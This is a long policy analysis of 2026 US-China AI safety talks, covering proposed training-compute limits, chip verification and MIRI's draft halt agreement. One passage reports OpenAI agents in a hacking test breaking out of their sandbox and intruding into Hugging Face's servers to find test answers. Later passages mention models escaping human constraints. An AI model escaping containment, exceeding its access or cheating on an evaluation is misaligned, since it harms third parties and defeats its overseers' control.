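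Hausenloy's threat is weaker than it looks. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs only about six megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Developers are learning to train one model across many such clusters, so a government could spread a forbidden project over sites that nobody would notice from their electricity use. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, since fewer than 20 factories matter for making them. Hausenloy's location trackers are therefore a better idea than his search for power consumption.

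Trump received another appeal during the Beijing summit. According to Independent Journal Review's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How* (2026), neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence as the heads of AI companies do. Both see AI as a powerful technology for hacking, biology and intelligence work. If this is right, both sides could easily sign a promise not to build superintelligence, because neither expects to have it. For the same reason, neither would concede much to get that promise from the other.

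A freeze would also leave the two countries where they stand, with the United States ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) argued in October that China will not agree to pacing if that puts it permanently in second place. He concluded that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. His approach combines restraint with pressure, but it fits badly with McGuire's position. McGuire told Mallaby that keeping as large a lead as possible should be enduring American policy, and Beijing has little reason to value American restraint if the United States intends to stay ahead permanently.

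American restraint is useful in a negotiation only if Beijing believes the Americans would otherwise carry on, so it matters here which government worries more. A president as alarmed as Amodei would want to slow down anyway, so Beijing could wait for the restraint without offering anything in return. An unworried president could credibly threaten to carry on, but might see no reason to offer restraint. When Xi called for safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). American restraint would therefore be a valuable concession, but Trump would offer it only if he wanted something from Beijing more than he wanted speed.

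### When Beijing holds the lever

Scher and Thiergart end their report with three short stories about the future, which they call plausible but not necessarily their main predictions. In one, set in early 2026, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system that can do almost any job a person could do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. Beijing fears that Americans will use it to set off an intelligence explosion and threatens war unless American development stops.

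To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments agree that China will verify that American AI is advancing slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has too few chips to need much checking. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or a share of the wealth they create.

The story starts from almost the conditions McGuire wants to bring about, with a commanding American lead and a Chinese government that regards American AI as a profound threat. McGuire expects such a government to have little leverage and to settle for modest American limits. In the story, fear gives the Chinese government leverage because it would rather risk war than live beside a rival with superintelligence. Which outcome follows depends on whether Washington believes the threat of war. Washington could probably tell that a merely uneasy Chinese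 leadership was bluffing, but a leadership that expected to be at America's mercy within months might not be. More Chinese worry would therefore eventually make things worse for Washington.

In this story, Beijing mainly fears what an adversary could do with superintelligence. Fear of loss of control could lead to the same threat, since a system that escaped from its American developers would endanger China too.

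Part of the imbalance would remain even without any threat of war, because inspectors have to go where the chips are. An agreement with identical rules for both countries would still send most inspectors to the country with most of the chips. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But that concentration would also make the United States the most closely inspected country in the agreement.

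Beijing could gain a milder kind of leverage from American caution. Geopolitechs observed that if Washington required a review of every Mythos-class model before release, American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. Washington would then need China to adopt similar reviews, and Beijing could ask for something in return.

### Safety as containment

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese policy analysts suspect that an American safety proposal that comes with new limits on chips is really meant to constrain China's rise. Some also worry that joint tests would let American intelligence see inside Chinese laboratories. Others doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election or survive Congress, and fear that a later administration would use China's concessions as evidence that China had failed to comply.

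Anthropic's public positions have fueled these suspicions. Amodei's September essay called for safety and chip limits together, and Beijing dismissed it. In May, Paul Triolo had objected to an Anthropic policy memo that took a similar line. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him as saying that publicly blaming Chinese progress on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" would make technical talks harder.

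McGuire's reply is that Beijing need not trust American motives as long as it fears being caught, and that rivals can agree on safety while competing fiercely. He told Mallaby that Americans had quietly cooperated with the Russians on the coded locks that keep a stolen nuclear weapon from being used. Recent events give him some support. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that Trump and Xi reached an agreement in November 2026 to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, even as Washington strengthened a ban on Chinese companies.

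But a lock on a nuclear weapon barely reduces its owner's military strength, whereas McGuire wants China to accept limits on its AI. His own account of Chinese thinking suggests that Beijing would see an offer made under maximum pressure as a trap. He wrote that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

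The objection has less force against offering chips, because Washington would be easing its controls. It still applies somewhat, because if Washington offers to lift the controls in return for safety measures, Beijing will also see that Washington could reimpose them.

### Whether safety should have a price

Most of the specialists who favour talks would refuse to trade at all. Singer wrote in May 2026 that Washington should reject "chips for safety", as it had in 2024, and that a grand bargain was neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander said the United States "should not even be contemplating" giving China more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open models. They also objected that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and said safety talks should not become a second way of limiting what Chinese models can do.

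Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, on moral and practical grounds, that governments should not exchange tariff truces and chip access for promises about dangers that cross every border. She wanted the safety talks kept separate from the economic contest. A safety measure that is part of a trade deal can collapse in a dispute over goods such as soybeans.

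Mallaby's answer comes from nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power on condition that they did not use it to build a bomb. He thinks this bargain over an existential risk worked "not badly". The example is fair, but it fits the rest of the world better than China, because the treaty's bargain was with countries that had no bomb, and China already has advanced AI. McGuire reminded him that China did not join the treaty until 1992. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, objected that a nuclear weapon is recognisably a weapon, whereas the same AI model has both innocent and dangerous uses.

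Refusing to trade works well for measures that each government would adopt alone, such as testing models for help with biological weapons, but less well for pacing, where a government that fears being overtaken has good reason to make its restraint conditional. Sheehan's parallel action cannot make one government's restraint depend on the other's. Anyone who wants more than shared testing methods will probably have to bargain, and the least objectionable exchange is restraint for restraint, because each side's restraint reduces the same danger and neither government has to be offered chips in return.

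### Hiding and exaggerating worry

Once concern about AI affects what each government can get in a negotiation, both have reasons to misrepresent it. If Washington offers concessions in return for safety measures, Beijing gains by looking careless. Chinese officials who had planned to require pathogen tests could postpone them and offer them later as a concession. If Beijing is the one offering concessions, in return for American restraint, it does better to look calm, because Washington could demand more from a government that seemed eager. And if fear would make a Chinese threat more believable, Beijing has reason to look terrified. American officials would also be tempted, for instance, to play down their alarm about their own laboratories while offering to slow them.

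The H200 offer shows how hard the result would be to interpret. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took China's failure to accept it as a reason not to relax the controls any further. China may prefer to build up its own chipmakers, but a buyer that wanted Blackwell chips would also have reason to appear uninterested in the older H200.

The usual remedy is to watch for a costly signal, an act a government would be unlikely to take unless it were as concerned as it claims. China could send one by stopping its companies from releasing their most capable models openly, which would lose them users abroad. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he was not sure how much longer it could keep its models open. If Beijing imposed such a limit unprompted, it would be good evidence of worry, though not necessarily about loss of control. If Washington had offered chips in exchange,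 China's desire for the chips would be enough to explain the limit.

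## A US-China agreement to halt superintelligence

Hausenloy appealed to Trump for a ban on superintelligence but barely described one. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published the full text of a proposed agreement, in fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The researchers think this could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models.

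Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they expect both to reconsider once leaders understand the danger. They do not claim that Beijing is more worried than Washington, so their draft does not rely on that premise. It does rely on the most demanding form of the concession claim, which must hold for Washington as well as Beijing.

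### What the two governments would sign

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations called FLOPs.

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** training is illegal.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They must open their code and data to review and use only techniques on an approved list.
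- **Below 10²²:** anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate rule forbids using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an older model, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them.

Scher and colleagues set these limits low because a limit that turned out to be too high could be fatal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it again would be illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in this proposal and three others, which would start their bans at 10 to 1,000 times as many operations.

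An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its decisions would need the consent of both, and either could veto the rulings of the technical body that did the daily work.

Enforcement would depend on controlling chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would not sell any to countries outside the agreement.

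Chip limits would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years a single H100 chip could do what takes 16 today. Their proposal would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

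A government that suspected cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, which leaves a serious gap because the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected country no right to refuse them. Scher (2026) noted in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member of the convention has ever used the procedure.

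If the council were deadlocked, each government would rely on its own intelligence services and on what the draft calls "protective actions". Except in emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans come first. The last resort is to sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues spelled this out because they think the threat deters better when everyone understands it. The threat is believable against a small country outside the agreement, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting an attack on its own soil. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed the work.

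### Thirteen Chinese statements

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated on 13 October 2026, argues that China is a possible partner. It lists 13 statements and actions as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The table counts each entry once, under the strongest position it contains.

| Speaker | General call for governance, or a limit on one use | Fear of losing control or of extinction | Support for stopping | Total |
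|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Diplomats and the foreign ministry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Standards committee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scientists and scholars | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

Leaders said the least about loss of control. Of their four entries, only Xi's July 2026 speech mentions it. The other three are Ding Xuexiang's warning about reckless competition, Premier Li Qiang's request for a global governance framework, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The only entry MIRI added to the July version of the memo is from the standards committee's September 2026 safety framework.

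Of the officials, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, used the language closest to a call for a halt. He told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". But he was asking for a way to switch off a dangerous system, which is compatible with building ever stronger ones. The only entry that supports stopping development is about Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

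MIRI could have made a stronger case. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reported that Chinese diplomats have also floated "pausing" AI development. The article does not name the diplomats or describe the pause, but a formal offer to pause would support MIRI's case more than all five entries from scientists.

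In its 2023 initiative, China's foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, but that is far short of consenting to a halt. Beijing could get that institution and still train models of any size. China's proposals also conflict with MIRI's draft agreement in places. China wants a broad role for the United Nations and asks the West to share AI technology with poor countries, whereas the draft would leave the main decisions to two governments and deny chips to anyone who stayed out. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had also ruled out intrusive audits of model weights and training data, which the draft's technical body could demand.

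The memo is therefore good evidence for the weak form of the premise but almost no evidence for the concession claim. MIRI itself credits China only with "a willingness to engage".

### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at the Capitol

Two of the memo's scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined a panel at the US Capitol by video on 29 April 2026, about two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to speak alongside Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

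Zeng supported halting the development of superintelligence, referring to the 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Zeng described this as a joint position with Tegmark and Xue, and said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

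But he does not want a permanent halt. He told the panel that completely safe AI may be mathematically impossible, that people should make it as safe as they can before moving on, and that a "super altruistic" AI might one day live alongside humans. He had also argued for caution in Chinese state media. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran an interview with him headed "Better slow than sorry", so his view is at least permissible in China.

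Xue was more careful, saying that international efforts had been too fragmented to work well and proposing that the two countries develop safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols together. He described China as balancing innovation with safety and reserving heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. The Economist wrote that both men called for efforts to regulate "and even slow" AI development. This is true of Zeng, but Xue did not call for a slowdown or a halt in the answers his own institute published in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

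Xue, who asked for less than Zeng, has higher standing in government and better access to officials. He chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and worked with Xue on the committee's principles. Both also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a coalition rather than an agency, with an unclear relationship to the government. Both men can put arguments to officials, but neither can commit China to anything.

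The reaction in Washington was hostile. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

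### Checking the data centres

A few simple verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed could start at once. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Governments could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

Limits on cabling would need only small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data exchange with the outside, but they could not usefully join other groups of chips in a large training run.

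Other methods need years of work. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how long its signals take to reach servers at known locations, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the proof. A secure processor attached to each chip could record the chip's activity and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the casing. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, they argued, physical access can often make up for missing technology.

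Later work has mostly confirmed this picture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video inspections as relatively established and location checks by signal delay as new, and suggests testing such methods on export controls before relying on them in a wider agreement. There has also been some technical progress, such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which works on how to check the data flowing in and out of a cluster when neither side trusts the other's chips.

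### Secret projects

All of those methods work only on known buildings or chips, and a government that meant to cheat would use hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the weakest point of any such agreement. The table combines their estimates of what outsiders could see with Scher and colleagues' figures for how fast a cluster would reach the banned level.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Visibility from outside |
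|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Those odds apply when nobody is trying to hide. If a government carefully concealed its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They caution that their satellite figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may detect more.

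The draft sets a limit of 16 chips, but satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times larger. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit would be hard to enforce, but they reply that governments would also have sales records, interviews, informers and the right to inspect. A secret project needs many people, and the two governments would sign only if fear of superintelligence were widespread, so somebody on the project would probably reveal it. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

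This argument is reasonable, and it is unusual in depending on worry among engineers rather than leaders. But an engineer in a secret Chinese laboratory would have to report a state secret to a body that passes everything it learns to Washington. Scher and colleagues concede that government payments to informers could look like paying citizens to defect.

Secret research would be even harder to find than secret training. Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban, from whistleblowing, which governments could use immediately, to monitoring what chips are doing, which needs much more development. He also cites a finding that developers made about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Under the draft, a cluster of that size would be legal and unmonitored. Scher answers that many ideas fail at larger scale, so cheaters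 would eventually need big clusters. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this speculative.

The draft is out of date in one important respect. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Inspectors would now also have to check how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder. Automation also weakens their reply about informers. Scher pointed out that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips, so few people would know enough to inform on it.

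### Two governments with a veto

The agreement would give the United States and China lasting power over other countries' AI. They could amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips and could face military action if they tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries already dominate AI, that a small council can act faster, and that it could admit other powers later. Members would also keep supervised access to chips and existing models. The point about speed is sound, but Beijing presents itself as a champion of developing countries and would find this arrangement awkward to defend.

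An equal vote might still appeal to Beijing. The Economist reported that China's experience of "unequal treaties" in the 19th century has made its officials wary of any deal that might lock it into second place. Under the draft, China would have the same veto as the United States, and American and Chinese companies would have to stop at the same training limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks, so Washington may be harder to persuade.

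Critics also fear that the agreement would strengthen governments against their own citizens, since it requires them to monitor researchers and training runs. The draft's answer is that without a halt, control of superintelligence could fall to one to ten people, which would be far worse. Scher accepted in his later paper that a government could use the same tools for political repression. That danger is greatest in countries such as China, where courts and newspapers cannot object.

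### Consent

Neither government has given any sign that it would agree to a halt. Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing has little reason to admit American inspectors to its data centres or cap ordinary training to prevent something it isn't attempting. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, doubts that China's concern is real, and told The Economist that Chinese statements about safety are meant "to make the Americans look bad".

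Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. They offer their draft agreement as a text to have ready if leaders change their minds, and they sketch one way to reach a halt in stages. First, the two governments would issue a joint declaration and pledge not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Second, they would set up secure channels, tell each other about their most powerful systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. Third, they would negotiate limits, and the halt would come fourth.

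The early stages require only the weak form of the premise, and the alert system that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But a government can want a hotline for its own reasons and never go further. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University expects real momentum to come only after a tragic accident, as it did after the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl meltdown. Scher and colleagues warn that by the time the two countries are frightened enough to sign an agreement, neither might be able to verify it, because chips will have spread and governments will have had time to build secret data centres.

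## How the premise held up during the talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. These meetings are a better test of the premise than scientists' statements, because each government had to decide what to request, offer and refuse.

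### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Some Chinese experts already wanted official talks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the two governments to revive their AI dialogue. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

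On 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the AI model Mythos in an essay on US-China relations. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It also argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead other countries towards effective rules. That argument was flattering to Beijing whether or not Beijing feared loss of control.

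Around the summit, neither government publicly made loss of control the subject of the planned AI talks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety before the summit. China's foreign ministry later announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between governments, but did not say what it would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a concern about misuse.

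Bessent expected the talks between Beijing and Washington to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. The delay suggests that at least one government felt little urgency, but it doesn't show which one caused it.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech that included his first known mention of *shikong* (loss of control) as a risk specific to AI. He made four points, on open innovation, safety and control, exchange between civilisations, and global governance. Party writers repeated the safety point in almost the same words for the rest of the year. They wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses so that AI "always remains under human control", in the English wording quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

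Xi's speech was also about openness. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one commentator's first impression was that Xi had taken a strong stand for keeping AI open, and he thought Xi became livelier when the speech turned to open source. A speaker's liveliness is weak evidence, but openness does conflict with preventing loss of control, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Xi may not have thought loss of control was close enough to require choosing between them.

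China's most tangible step that month was about access to AI. It launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, China's pitch to developing countries was that they could share the technology instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

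A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Zhong explained that the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to find the limits of their abilities, but had not allowed them direct access to the internet. The agents broke through the barrier to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

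Zhong then used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that covers the Earth in paperclips to show that an AI system can be dangerous without malice. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely, presented the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. The DigiChina specialists had been unsure whether China's leaders were concerned about alignment. The commentary doesn't settle that question, but it shows that a writer for the Party's own journal understood the problem and could explain it.

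Zhong proposed improving governance while continuing development. He faulted the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation, and the United States for leaving safety to the market, with the OpenAI incident as proof. This made loss of control an argument for China's own approach, and an easy one to make because the accident had happened to an American company. But Zhong also asked all leading AI companies, which would include Chinese ones, to be cautious and to set clear limits on what agents may decide.

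### Alarm in America, reassurance from Beijing

Americans raised the loudest alarm of the year in September, but most of it came from people who build AI rather than from their government. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his former employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced Coxon's post, which had 170 million views, and a reply from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei's call for pacing followed within days, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it.

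Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, said that the heads of Chinese laboratories were not writing similar warnings. Smith concluded that Americans needed to make China "properly scared" and assumed, contrary to the premise, that Beijing was the side that still needed convincing.

Warnings about the dangers of AI reached readers in China. The website of the state newspaper Guangming Daily carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. But when Amodei asked for AI development to slow down, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering".

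Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September. His two leading worries were social stability and cyberthreats. According to The Straits Times, the threats to social stability included large-scale "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what people think, and the cyberthreats included tools that make it easier to collect sensitive personal information. Chen emphasised these threats from people who use AI in the same week that Americans were arguing about human survival. He didn't mention extinction, but that doesn't prove he considers it impossible.

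China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was more concerned with the systems themselves. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, also published in September, named self-improvement and deception as risks, adding detail to version 2.0's coverage of loss of control. The framework is guidance for companies and standards writers, not law. It shows that Chinese technical officials take loss of control seriously, even though Chen's essay shows that the country's top security official had other priorities.

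Washington was just as divided. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported his promise to encourage the technology rather than restrain it. Bessent had already ruled out a pause. Yet the same administration was running the informal licensing system that the Center for American Progress described, and had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, one of the strongest interventions either government made against a frontier model that year.

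### The first dialogue

Washington and Beijing held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, during what Global Times called the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and, by his own account, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal became the clearest practical result of the September summit. If Bessent's account is right, it came from Washington, although the premise holds that Beijing is the more worried government.

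On the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi, Trump wrote in a post quoted by Roytburg that AI would be a big topic, but that he and China both wanted to leave it alone. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

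Roytburg thought Xi had echoed speakers at the UN Security Council the day before, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, but Xi had used nearly the same phrase since 2023 and had no need to borrow it. Trump's description of China's position was also more accurate than it sounds, because although Xi spoke of control, neither he nor the Party commentators on his July speech had asked anyone to build AI more slowly.

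At the summit, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their announcements differed slightly. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that the dialogue would next meet by November and that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used the term "AI" and reported that the next round would be in November. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

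Trump's phrase "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind, including chatbots and chip-design tools. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore doesn't show that either government had started negotiating about systems that might escape human control.

The channel was similarly vague, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts valued the new working groups mainly because the groups might stop disputes from getting worse.

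### What each side did next

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt his new term and gave regulators 60 days to define it in law. The White House also secured a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The order was partly meant to bring the states' varied AI rules, some of which were more demanding than the voluntary agreement, under federal oversight.

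China's side of the agenda became clearer in early October, when the state broadcaster's social media account returned to the subject in a friendlier tone than in August. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to deal with specific problems in November. The account set out three tasks:

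- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control
- settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them
- place AI within the wider exchange between the two countries, with a full part for China and a hearing for other countries

The second task is the best evidence from the talks that Beijing's concern covers loss of control in the narrow sense. The writer referred to models that go out of control and "escape" (逃逸), which excludes most other meanings of *shikong*. The writer also wanted consequences for a government that failed to report, which would make the channel stricter than anything announced in September.

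Such rules would also suit Beijing because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies, so a strict duty to report would have given China more information than it had to give up. The proposal is therefore equally consistent with a fear of runaway AI and a wish to know what is going on inside OpenAI. A better test of that fear would be whether Beijing accepted the same deadlines for Chinese laboratories.

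Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November as being to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", compare how the two countries test models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The last phrase is close to Xi's language about human control. Bessent also expected new areas of risk management to emerge as the technology advanced. By then, the two governments' descriptions of the talks were more alike than their leaders' speeches.

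### "Threaten human survival"

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a long essay on the problems of global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) listed dangers that had already appeared: faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgement into a wider conflict. The author considered it "more alarming" that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

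In an essay two months earlier, Chen had worried about what hostile people could do with AI. Qing Yuan went well beyond that, describing an alignment failure that involved no hostile person. The journal repeated the passage on its website on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it.

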